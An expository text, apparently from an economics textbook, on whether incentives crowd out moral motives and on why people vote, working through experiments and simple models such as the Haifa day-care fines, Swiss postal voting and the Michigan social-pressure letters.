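Economists traditionally took tastes as given and left psychologists to explain them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought that economists who did this stopped looking for an explanation too early. If economists can say that people bought more umbrellas because they came to like umbrellas, they can explain any purchase the same way. Stigler and Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, so that economists have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. This assumption is stronger than the textbook one, which allows tastes to differ between people.

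Stigler and Becker applied the idea to habits that seem to change tastes. The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. In their account, a listener wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and the skill she has built up by listening. Suppose an hour of her time is worth 20. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so a unit costs 20. Years later she gets two units an hour, so a unit costs 10. She consumes more appreciation because its price has fallen, although her utility function is the same. If she goes from 5 units to 14, her listening time rises from 5 hours to 7. If she goes only to 8 units, her listening time falls to 4 hours.

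Past heroin use, by contrast, makes euphoria more expensive to produce, so the user gets less of it. But if her demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price, she takes more heroin than before.

Stigler and Becker judged the assumption that tastes are constant by its usefulness and did not claim to have proved it. They knew of no important behaviour that had been explained by different or unstable tastes. They admitted they could not explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

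Their rule is a useful check on stories about incentives. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) opens with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked for the White House in the early 1950s. He recalled that staff willingly came in on Saturday mornings until the president ordered overtime pay, after which Saturday meetings almost disappeared. The pay may have spoiled the staff's sense of importance, but it also made Saturday meetings more expensive for the government, and that alone might explain why there were fewer.

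But nobody can observe "music capital" directly, so an economist can invent a change in it almost as easily as a change in taste. The theory also holds constant only the ranking of final products such as music appreciation. The listener's ranking of concert tickets against restaurant meals still changes as she gains skill. If a fine wore away someone's "civic capital", so that doing her duty satisfied her less, Stigler and Becker could say that her tastes had stayed the same. She would still rank bundles of goods differently under the fine, and a government that relied on her old ranking would mispredict her behaviour.

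### How institutions shape preferences

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, traces the assumption of given tastes back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine men springing up fully grown, like mushrooms. The opposing view is that an economy helps shape the preferences of the people who live in it. Economists call preferences endogenous if they depend on the institutions or policies under study.

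Bowles describes several ways in which markets and jobs could shape people's tastes. A market can lead people to see a choice as a business matter, or to feel more or less in control of what they do. It also affects who meets whom and how often, and therefore whether a reputation for fairness is worth having. Jobs train habits of mind that people take home with them. Parents and schools may also encourage the traits that employers reward.

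A change in behaviour when the rules change does not prove that preferences have changed, since a selfish person also acts differently when prices change. Bowles therefore requires a new preference to explain behaviour in other situations as well. He cites an experiment by Breer and Locke (1965), who gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours and found changes in their attitudes to apparently unrelated matters, including family life. He concedes that the evidence for most of these effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic. The differences in generosity among the fifteen small-scale societies fit his view, but a comparison of societies cannot show whether the economy or the values came first.

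### Separability

Policymakers need to know whether a payment changes people's moral motives. Separability is the assumption that it does not, so the effects of the payment and the motives add up. An economist can accept that people are generous and still assume separability.

In the river fund, a resident who values each neighbour's payoff at a = 0.6 of her own puts a value of 0.72 on the benefit her neighbours get from each 1 she gives. Her net gain from each 1 is 0.4 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.12, so she gives her whole 100. If the regional government then adds a subsidy of 0.1 for each 1 she gives, her gain rises to 0.22 under separability.

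Suppose instead that the subsidy makes the fund feel like a business transaction, and *a* drops to 0.4. Her gain is then 0.4 + 0.48 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.02, so she gives nothing. If all four residents are like her, nobody claims the subsidy, the government spends nothing on it, and each resident ends up with 100 instead of 160.

The table shows what she gains from giving 1 at different levels of subsidy. In the third column, any subsidy lowers a to 0.4. In the last column, every 0.1 of subsidy lowers a by 0.2 until a reaches zero.

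| Subsidy | a stays at 0.6 | Any subsidy lowers a to 0.4 | a falls as the subsidy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

If the mere presence of a subsidy reduces the resident's concern for her neighbours, the government should pay either nothing or more than 0.12. If her concern falls as the subsidy grows, she stops giving at any subsidy between about 0.09 and 0.6. With a larger subsidy she gives again, but she no longer cares about her neighbours and is giving for the money.

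Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call these two patterns categorical and marginal crowding out. Both are crowding out of motives, not the crowding out of gifts by taxes. In their model, giving one more unit has a moral value of v₀ when there is no subsidy. With a subsidy of s, the moral value is:

v(s) = v₀(1 + c + ms)

Here c measures the effect of there being a subsidy at all, and m the effect of its size. Introducing the subsidy changes the benefit of giving, per unit of subsidy, by:

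1 + v₀(c/s + m)

Separability means that c and m are both zero, so the effect is 1. The resident starts with v₀ = 0.72, and a subsidy of 0.1 reduces it by a third. The effect is therefore 1 − 0.72 × (1/3)/0.1, or −1.4, which matches the fall from 0.12 to −0.02. A selfish person has a v₀ of zero and so no moral motive to lose. The most public-spirited people have the most to lose, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments in which these people's motives weakened the most.

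An incentive can increase contributions and still crowd out unselfish motives. Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) had 192 German students play a public goods experiment, in some cases with a bonus for whoever contributed most. A selfish student would have contributed 25 without the bonus and 50 with a high one, while the actual averages were 37 and 53. The high bonus raised the average contribution by 16, but the amount students gave beyond what a selfish person would give fell from 12 to 3.

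Incentives sometimes strengthen moral motives, an effect economists call crowding in. Juan Camilo Cárdenas ran an experiment on the use of a shared resource with villagers in rural Colombia who live off similar resources, forests and fisheries. Without any penalty, they took 44% less than would have maximised their own earnings. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than would have maximised their earnings given the fine. A larger fine made almost no further difference, so the fine seems to have worked as a reminder that the resource was shared.

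*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles, 2008) describes a similar Colombian experiment with a different result. Villagers facing a fine at first took close to the amount that was best for the group, but by the last three rounds they were acting almost entirely selfishly. Groups whose members could talk to one another and faced no fine continued to hold back. So even with similar people and a similar problem, it is hard to predict whether a fine will help.

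### Changed situations and changed tastes

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives weakened people's existing motives (crowding out) more often than they strengthened them (crowding in). They attribute most of the crowding out to what people infer about their situation from an incentive.

An incentive can reflect badly on the person who imposes it. In a trust experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), some investors could threaten to fine the trustee for returning too little. Trustees returned less when an investor made the threat, and more when an investor could have made it but chose not to. Only a third of the investors chose not to make the threat, and they earned 50% more than those who made it.

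People also dislike being controlled. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), "employers" could set a minimum level of output or leave the choice to the worker. Setting a minimum reduced output, even though it prevented selfish workers from producing nothing. When the minimum was low, the employers who imposed it made half as much profit as the others. Most workers agreed that the minimum was a sign of distrust, so it is difficult to tell whether they resented the control itself or reacted to what it revealed about the employer. Distrust is less likely to explain the behavior of the toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello (2008). Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after getting a toy as a reward they helped 40% less.

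Finally, an incentive can suggest to people that the situation is one in which they look after themselves. In a dictator experiment in Accra, dictators who knew that an onlooker could fine them for meanness gave 30% less than dictators without an onlooker. People who regularly attended church or mosque gave more than others in the ordinary experiment, but not when there was an onlooker.

None of this requires anyone's underlying tastes to change. A trustee may always have wanted to repay people who trust her but not people who threaten her, and she learns from the fine which kind of person she is facing. An economist who includes intentions in her utility function can predict that she will return less without changing the function, while one who includes only goods will conclude that her tastes have shifted. Much of the evidence against given tastes is therefore really evidence against goods-only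 utility.

Incentives can also affect which values people learn. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people tend to copy the values that seem common around them. When the state pays for good deeds, onlookers attribute the deeds to the money and underestimate how many of their fellow citizens are public-spirited. Fewer people then acquire public-spirited values, even though the payment makes good deeds less costly.

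Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own eating habits to distinguish a change in tastes from a response to a new situation. Both ate more pasta after moving to Italy. If they go back to potatoes or arepas when they return home, only their situation has changed, but if they keep eating pasta, they have acquired a taste for it. Similarly, an effect that outlasts the incentive suggests that tastes have changed. Falkinger and colleagues (2000) found that students who had played a public goods experiment with an effective incentive contributed 26% less after the incentive ended than students who had never had one.

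Meier (2007) found something similar outside the laboratory, among 11,379 Swiss university students. Those whose gifts to two funds for needy students were matched for a semester gave more during that time, but afterwards they were less likely to give at all. Over the whole period, average gifts fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

A lasting effect could still reflect something people have learned about the situation rather than a change in their preferences. Earlier research had found that people make lower offers in ultimatum experiments when the instructions call them buyers and sellers, but a selfish proposer would also offer less if he thought a "buyer" was less likely to reject a low offer. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, therefore measured preferences more directly. Carpenter had participants make 24 choices about dividing money with a stranger,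 then had most of them bargain or compete, and then gave them eight more such choices. Competition reduced their concern for others, partly because people had treated one another more opportunistically. The experiment lasted only one session, so it may have captured a passing mood. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which takes much longer than that.

### Late parents and sick firefighters

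The best-known example of an incentive that backfired comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents at ten centres came late to collect their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

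At those six centres, the average number of late pickups per week rose from 8 before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. In the four weeks after the fine ended, the average was almost 19. At the other four centres, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Many readers took this as proof that the fine had destroyed the parents' sense of obligation. In that account, parents had seen the teacher's staying late as a kindness they should not abuse. The fine turned her time into a service they could buy cheaply, since babysitters charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. To explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed, however, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

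Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation in which parents are perfectly selfish and their tastes never change. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who came late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. When the centre introduced a small fine, parents learned that it would do nothing worse, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between the two accounts, but the selfish one explains the last four weeks more simply. The most famous evidence against given tastes is therefore compatible with both given tastes and narrow self-interest.

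Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) replicated the result in one further field study, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, which tracked individual families at ten centres. The managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein phone them and ask about the study. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced, and it rose further when the fine ended. It increased most in families that had often been late before and presumably had most use for the extra time, which is consistent with either explanation.

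In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues got the opposite result from an online version. They described the situation to people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small tasks and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness that people expected of themselves, and the study found no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the original had suggested. But people who imagine a fine may not foresee how they would treat it after paying it a few times.

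The case of the Boston firefighters is more dramatic and harder to interpret. In December 2001 the fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days, after which it would dock pay. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner responded by cancelling their holiday bonuses, and over the next year the firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

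Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think that many firefighters were angry and gave up an ethic of working even when unwell. That seems likely, but there was no comparison group, and the year's total also reflects the loss of the bonuses. The firefighters may have read "fifteen days" as an allowance to use up. Or they may have always repaid bad treatment in kind, in which case the department changed their opinion of their employer but not their tastes.

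### Paying for blood and vaccination

The debate about crowding out of motives goes back to Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), he compared Britain, where donors gave blood without pay, with the United States, where many people sold it. He argued that a market for blood discourages people from giving. He also thought it makes the supply less safe, because sellers have a reason to hide an illness.

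Few economists accepted the argument about motives. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that a market for blood only adds an option, since anyone who wanted to donate for nothing still could, and he asked why it should make people less willing to give. His question is hard to answer if tastes are given. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes consider the doubts reasonable for their time, because there was little evidence that moral motives mattered much and even less that payment weakened them. A later answer to Arrow is that once some people sell blood, giving it reveals less about the giver.

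Mellström and Johannesson tested Titmuss's claim in Sweden in 2008. They invited students to take the health examination required of new blood donors and offered some about $7 to take it. The payment lowered the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30% but did not significantly change the share of men. The effect disappeared when students could give the money to charity.

Trials with actual donations have mostly contradicted Titmuss. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Small gifts increased donations, and more valuable gifts increased them further. The share of donors turned away as ineligible did not rise. In a later experiment by the same researchers, gift cards worth $5 to $15 also increased donations and had no long-term effect after the offer ended. A T-shirt or a gift card may feel less like a wage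 than cash does, so we cannot infer from these trials what would happen in a cash market.

Part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have given blood at a nearby drive that offered no incentive. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes such substitution as a more serious concern in many settings than the crowding out of motives. It reports that incentives often increase public-spirited behaviour at a reasonable cost, but may draw people away from other good causes.

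The Covid-19 pandemic led to some of the largest tests. In a Swedish trial in 2021, Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered people about $24 for a first dose of vaccine, which raised the vaccination rate by roughly 4 percentage points from 72%. A follow-up published in 2023 ruled out even small negative effects on people's uptake of later doses, their morals and their trust in vaccination.

People who have already decided against a vaccine may react differently. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults in which one in seven were willing to have the vaccine without payment but declined it when asked to consider a payment. Mentioning money also reduced the share who thought the vaccine safe by 9 percentage points, perhaps because people wondered why anyone would need to pay them to have it. The Swedish results deserve more weight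 for a general programme because they come from vaccination records rather than stated willingness, but the American experiment is a reason for caution about offering payment in a campaign aimed at the last holdouts.

Pooled results also depend on the activity studied. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 psychological experiments, which typically measured whether people continued a task in their free time. Rewards for doing the task, completing it or doing it well lowered this measure by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while praise raised it. However, becoming less interested in a puzzle is rather different from ceasing to care about one's neighbours.

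At work, the two kinds of motive seem to coexist. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of forty years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when pay depended directly on performance, as we would expect if incentives crowd out other motives, but the review concluded that the two are not necessarily opposed. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes earlier evidence on paying landowners to protect nature as mixed, and notes that the worry about crowding out is greatest for the period after payments stop.

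### Does assuming selfishness make people selfish?

David Hume advised that in designing a constitution we should suppose every man to be a knave, someone who pursues only his private interest. He added that it was strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact". The economist Bruno Frey replied that a constitution designed for knaves may turn people into knaves, even though rules that restrain knaves seem prudent and should not harm anyone else.

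The river fund shows when Frey could be right. Four selfish residents give nothing with or without a subsidy of 0.1, so a legislator who plans only for knaves will think the subsidy harmless. But if the residents started with a = 0.6 and the subsidy lowers this to 0.4, the fund loses 400. A subsidy of 0.7 would lead either group to give everything. Hume's maxim is therefore safe only when the incentive is strong enough by itself to make people contribute.

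In 1987 the political scientist Steven Kelman made a charge against public choice theory similar to the one Frey makes against rules. The theory applies the economic model to politics and treats voters, politicians and officials as pursuing their own interests. Kelman argued that this often misdescribed government. He also thought it was dangerous, because officials and citizens who keep hearing that everyone in politics is selfish will see less reason to behave otherwise. *The Rational Choice Approach to Politics* (1991), which draws on Kelman, claims that the theory helps to perpetuate the selfish politics it describes.

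The leading public choice theorists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan responded in a 1988 article, *Is Public Choice Immoral?: The Case for the "Nobel" Lie*. The subtitle refers to Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that holds a city together, and to the prize Buchanan had won two years earlier. They took the worry seriously but defended the assumption of self-interest, much as Hume had, as a tool for comparing constitutional rules and not as a description of everyone in public life. The tool is useful because a society that trusts its rulers to be good has little protection against those who are not.

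This is a good reason to use the assumption when drafting rules, but it does not answer Kelman's concern about what happens when people come to believe it. Whether they become more selfish as a result is an empirical question. Economics students are an obvious group to study, since they hear the assumption more than almost anyone.

Economics students tend to behave more selfishly than others. In a public goods experiment by Marwell and Ames (1981), economics graduate students contributed about 20% of their money, compared with 49% for other participants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) found that 60% of economics majors refused to cooperate in this game, compared with 39% of other students.

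Such comparisons cannot show whether economics courses make people selfish or selfish people choose economics. Frank and his colleagues also asked students at the start and end of a semester questions such as whether they would return a lost envelope of cash. Answers became more cynical in a class that emphasised game theory than in a class on astronomy. This suggests that teaching affected the students, although only in what they said they would do.

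Later researchers used records of real gifts. Students at the University of Zurich decide each semester whether to give to two social funds. Frey and Meier (2003) found that economics students gave less because less generous students chose the subject, and that giving did not fall with further study of economics. At the University of Washington, Bauman and Rose (2011) also found that less generous students were more likely to major in economics, and that the courses did not change them. But students in other majors who took economics courses gave less afterwards. Perhaps the courses did not change the economics majors because they already thought like economists when they arrived.

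Girardi and colleagues studied students before and after they took one of four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content, and compared them with students who took none. Whichever course they took, students became no more selfish in experiments with real money, and no more inclined to think others were selfish. This counts against the simplest form of Kelman's charge, but it does not show what happens to people who spend a whole career in an institution whose rules treat them as selfish.

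## Voting and support for public policies

Public choice theorists have trouble explaining voting, the most common political act. Voting takes time, and one ballot almost never changes who wins a national election, yet in most democracies more people vote in these elections than abstain.

### The selfish voter's calculation

Anthony Downs described the problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and it became known as the paradox of voting. A selfish citizen votes only if:

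pB > C

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is how much better off she will be if her side wins, and C is what she gives up to vote. If she expects to gain 50 from her candidate winning and has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, her expected return from voting is 0.000005. If her time is worth 20 an hour, that return equals the value of about a thousandth of a second of her time.

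Even if all voters were selfish, some would still vote, because a single vote would decide the election if everybody else stayed at home. But Feddersen and Sandroni (2002) point out in *A Theory of Participation in Elections* that standard game-theoretic models predict low turnout in large electorates, while actual turnout is typically high. People also seem to respond to incentives that should be too small to notice. More people vote when the race looks close, and small increases in the time, effort or expense of voting can keep a significant number at home. A theory of turnout has to explain this sensitivity as well as the high turnout.

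### Voting for other people's benefit

In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan kept Downs's calculation but dropped narrow self-interest. Suppose the better candidate would bring an average benefit of b to each of N people, and the voter gives each of them a weight of a relative to herself. The expected return from voting is then roughly:

p × (b + aNb)

If 300 million people each gain 50 and the voter gives their gains a weight of 0.1, the benefit to others counts for 1.5 billion. She has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, so the expected return from this part is 150. Her own gain still adds only 0.000005.

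A weight of 0.1 is well below the 0.5 that a resident needed before she would give to the river fund, where each 1 she gave brought her neighbours only 1.2. If voting costs 10, each 1 the voter spends brings other people an expected 150.

The size of the electorate largely cancels out of this calculation. Suppose forecasters expect a candidate to get between 45 and 55% of the vote, with every result in that range equally likely. With 10,000 voters there are about 1,000 possible counts, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,000. With 10 million voters it is about 1 in a million, but a thousand times as many people stand to benefit. Suppose also that there are two residents for each voter and each resident would gain 50. A selfish voter's expected return then falls from 0.05 in the smaller electorate to 0.00005 in the larger one, while the return to a voter who gives others' gains a weight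 of 0.1 is 100 in both.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

A 1 in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote is realistic for some American voters. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls and the rules of the electoral college to estimate this chance a week before the 2008 presidential election. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. The table shows how the return to voting changes with this chance and the weight a voter gives to other people, for a benefit of 50 to each of 300 million people. The last row uses a made-up figure for a safe state.

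| Chance of deciding the election | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.01 | Weight of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 150 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 60 million | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

If voting costs 10, an American with an average chance of casting the deciding vote needs to put a weight of 0.04 on other people's welfare for voting to be worthwhile, which is very little altruism. If her chance is 1 in a billion, she needs a weight of 0.67, which is more than giving to the river fund requires.

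Some estimates of the chance that one vote decides an election are so low that no amount of altruism could make voting worthwhile. The philosopher Jason Brennan's calculation for an election the size of the 2004 presidential race gives a chance of about 1 in 10^2,659. His model treats each of 122 million voters as a coin that lands on one candidate 50.5% of the time, which in effect assumes that the result is already known. With so many voters, that candidate's share would almost never differ from 50.5% by more than 0.01 of a percentage point, so a tie is practically impossible.

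Toby Ord avoids this problem in *Casting the decisive vote* by calculating a minimum. He assumes only that the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. The peak can lie on only one side of the 50% line, so on the other side results must become more likely, or at least no less likely, towards the middle. That side has a total probability of at least pᵤ, the underdog's chance of winning, spread over about n/2 possible counts, where n is the number of voters. A tie is at least as likely as the average of these counts, so its probability is at least:

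pᵤ ÷ (n/2) = 2pᵤ/n

In an election with a million voters and an underdog with a 10% chance of winning, a vote has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive. Very close results do occur. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, depended on a single vote in one province.

Ord's minimum probability of casting a decisive vote is less helpful in elections with two levels, such as US presidential elections. A Californian is unlikely to face a tied vote in her state, and if the vote there were tied, the Republicans would probably be winning so easily elsewhere that California would not matter. Andrew Gelman, who discusses Ord's proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), thinks that voting is rational in close, high-stakes elections but not for everyone. In another essay, he suggests that voting may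 not be worth the time in Utah or Wyoming unless a local race is close.

The benefit of 50 is harder to defend than the probability. The blog post *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020) criticizes effective altruists for demanding careful measurement from charities while often just assigning a value to the difference between two candidates. Zach Barnett responds to this kind of doubt in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. For example, the American government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year, so if one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, the difference is worth $500 per citizen. This shows how much could be at stake, but not which candidate would spend the money more efficiently.

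An altruistic voter can have reason to vote even when she is quite unsure which candidate is better. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that her candidate would make people 50 better off and a 40% chance that he would make them 50 worse off, the expected benefit is 10 per person. The return from voting then falls from 150 to 30, which still exceeds the cost of 10. If she has no idea which candidate is better, the return falls to zero and she no longer has an altruistic reason to vote.

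Gelman says he does not think this explains why people vote. Many people in safe states vote, and few voters in close states could say whether their chance of deciding the election was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion.

### Duty and expression

Other explanations drop goods-only utility, so that people get something from the act of voting itself. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term D to Downs's formula for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen:

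pB + D > C

For a selfish voter pB is practically zero, so she votes if D is greater than C. Critics asked whether this explained anything, since an economist can always assume that D is large. Ordeshook acknowledges the question in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a short retrospective on the article. He recalls that he and Riker originally wrote the article to show that people respond to how competitive an election is, not to introduce the duty term. A fixed D can't explain that response, because it doesn't change with how close the election is.

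Geoffrey Brennan defended the assumption of self-interest with Buchanan, but in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) he and the philosopher Loren Lomasky compared voting to cheering at a match. A fan enjoys showing which side she is on, even though she does not think her shouting will change the score.

This theory of expressive voting can also help explain how people vote. Suppose a proposed levy to help the homeless would cost a voter 500, and she would get satisfaction worth 2 from voting for it. If her chance of deciding the referendum is 1 in a million, voting yes has an expected cost of 0.0005, so she does. She would reject the levy if the decision were hers alone, but an electorate of people like her would pass it.

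Experiments on this prediction have given mixed results. Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) had students vote on whether to tax everyone in the group and donate the money, and found little sign that they became more generous when a single vote mattered less. But Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) found that people were more likely to vote for the ethical option when their votes were less likely to decide the outcome.

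### Voters who follow a rule

Feddersen and Sandroni model a sense of duty that responds to circumstances. In their model, no single vote matters, and everyone would prefer society to spend less time and trouble on voting. Each voter asks what rule people on her side should follow, given what the other side is doing. The best rule is to vote only if your cost of voting is below a cut-off, which balances a better chance of winning against the total cost of voting. "Ethical" voters get a payoff D from following the rule, provided that doing so does not cost them more than D. A voter whose cost is above the cut-off follows the rule by staying at home.

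A simple version can be solved by hand. Suppose voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and each side would accept voting costs of up to 10 per head of population to turn certain defeat into certain victory. The share of ethical people on each side is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the others never vote. The table shows the results when D is large enough for ethical people to follow the rule.

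| Size of the smaller side | Ethical members of the smaller side who vote | Ethical members of the larger side who vote | Overall turnout | Smaller side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 71% | 35% | 50% |
| 30% | 74% | 48% | 28% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 30% | 18% | 17% |

Turnout is highest when the sides are equal. When one side is much larger, its members can win with a low turnout, so most of them have no obligation to vote. Members of the smaller side turn out at a higher rate but usually lose. Turnout also depends on the stakes. If victory mattered twice as much in the evenly divided electorate, all the ethical people would vote and turnout would reach 50%. The number of citizens doesn't affect turnout, because only proportions matter.

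John Harsanyi had earlier modeled voters as following the rule that is best for society. But if they all agreed on the better candidate, one vote would be enough, and everyone else should stay at home. In Feddersen and Sandroni's (2006) model, turnout is high because voters disagree, and each side's obligation depends on what the other side does.

Coate and Conlin (2004), in *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, tested a model of this kind on Texas referenda on alcohol sales. The model fitted the data well and did better than a simple model of expressive voting. This is encouraging, but local liquor votes suit the theory unusually well because the two sides are easy to identify and people tend to know how their neighbours feel.

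The Kantian preferences described earlier lead to a similar theory. In *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?* (Alger, Dierks and Laslier, 2025), a voter considers what the result would be if others, either everyone or only her own party's supporters, behaved as she does. Her utility already includes this imagined result, so unlike a rule-following voter, she does not need a separate payoff for doing her part.

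### Voting to tell others

People may also vote because they expect to be asked whether they did. *Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2016) builds on a model by William Harbaugh in which a non-voter who is asked can either admit it and feel ashamed, or lie and feel bad about lying. She will choose the less unpleasant option, and voting would spare her that unpleasantness each time she is asked. If the unpleasantness of admitting it is 4 and that of lying is 7, expecting five questions makes voting worth 20 to her.

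The theories make different predictions about close races, large electorates and secrecy about whether a person voted. The secret ballot in most countries hides only how people voted.

| Why people vote | Close race | Larger electorate | Nobody can find out who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benefit from the result | slightly higher turnout | turnout falls towards zero | no change |
| Other people's benefit from the result | higher turnout | little change | no change |
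| Fixed duty | no change | no change | no change |
| Expression | higher only if a close race is more exciting | no change | lower if people want an audience |
| Rule for one's side | higher turnout | no change | no change |
| Telling others | higher only if people ask more often | no change | lower turnout if lying is easy |

One person could have several of these motives, so evidence for one does not refute the others, though it can show that a theory is incomplete. In *Identifying the effect of election closeness on voter turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) compared daily counts of postal votes in Swiss referenda with the release dates of national polls. They found that people were more likely to vote when they expected a close result. Concern for others, rule-following or excitement could explain this, but a fixed sense of duty cannot.

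### Letters that revealed who voted

The best-known experiment on social pressure took place before a primary election in Michigan in August 2006. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, randomly assigned about 80,000 households to receive one of four letters and about 100,000 to receive none. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty. One added that researchers would check public records to see whether they voted. Another listed which members of the household had voted in two earlier elections. The strongest letter also listed the neighbours' records and promised an updated list after the primary.

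| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Researchers are watching | 32.2% |
| Household's own record | 34.5% |
| Household's and neighbours' records | 37.8% |

A letter showing neighbours' voting records raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, about as much as a visit from a canvasser. It cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing. The likely election result and the effort of voting were the same across the groups, so concern about the result cannot explain the difference in turnout.

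The experiment also tested whether outside pressure crowds out people's own sense of duty. If it did, the letters should have worked less well on regular voters, who presumably feel that duty most. Gerber and colleagues found that pressure had about the same effect on regular and occasional voters once they allowed for how likely each group was to vote anyway. At least in this case, the effects of the two motives seem to add together, as separability implies.

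The letters do not show that most people vote because they fear their neighbours. They created far more exposure than anyone normally faces, and they arrived before a quiet primary in which fewer than one in five registered voters voted. Many recipients phoned the researchers to ask to be taken off the list. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that the 2008 presidential contest later overshadowed the effect.

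In 2011, DellaVigna and colleagues measured a more ordinary kind of pressure by visiting households near Chicago where either all or none of the registered members had voted the year before. They used flyers as in the earlier fundraising experiment. When a flyer announced that the survey would ask about voting, non-voters became 20% less likely to take part. Voters did not become more likely to take part, so they apparently took little pride in saying they had voted.

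The researchers also offered some people $5, or a survey eight minutes shorter, for saying that they had not voted. Without the offer, about half of the non-voters lied. The offer rewarded them for telling the truth, and the share who lied fell by 12 percentage points. Voters had to lie to get the reward, and the share of them who lied rose by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

Based on these responses, looking like a voter instead of a non-voter was worth an estimated $7 on average each time someone asked, and lying felt as bad as losing about $7. People reported being asked about five times after the 2010 election. Together, these questions made voting worth about $15 more, not $35, because the feelings vary between people and non-voters can either lie or admit they didn't vote, whichever feels less bad. According to the model, turnout would have been 2 percentage points lower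 if nobody had asked. Turnout in the area was about 60%, so nearly all of it must have had other causes.

A direct test was less conclusive. Before the 2010 election, some households got flyers saying that researchers would come back and ask about voting. Their turnout was 1.3 percentage points higher than that of households that got an ordinary reminder. In 2012 the difference was only 0.1 points.

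### The Swiss postal ballot

Swiss cantons introduced postal voting at different times, so economists could compare turnout before and after the change. Voting by post is easier, so theories based only on the time and effort of voting predict higher turnout. But postal voters have no reason to walk to the polling station, where neighbours would see them.

*Social Incentives and Voter Turnout* (Funk 2010) found that postal voting had only a small effect on overall turnout, even though it made voting much easier. The effect was worse in small communities, where people are more likely to know who went to vote. *The Impact of Postal Voting on Participation* (Luechinger, Rosinger and Stutzer 2006) estimated that postal voting raised turnout by about 4.1 percentage points. The difference between small and large communities is better evidence for social pressure than either average effect, because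 postal voting can save most voters time while also removing a reason some people had to vote.

An earlier draft by Funk examined cantons that abolished a legal duty to vote. Turnout fell, although the authorities had hardly enforced the duty. People may have learned from the law what their fellow citizens expected of them.

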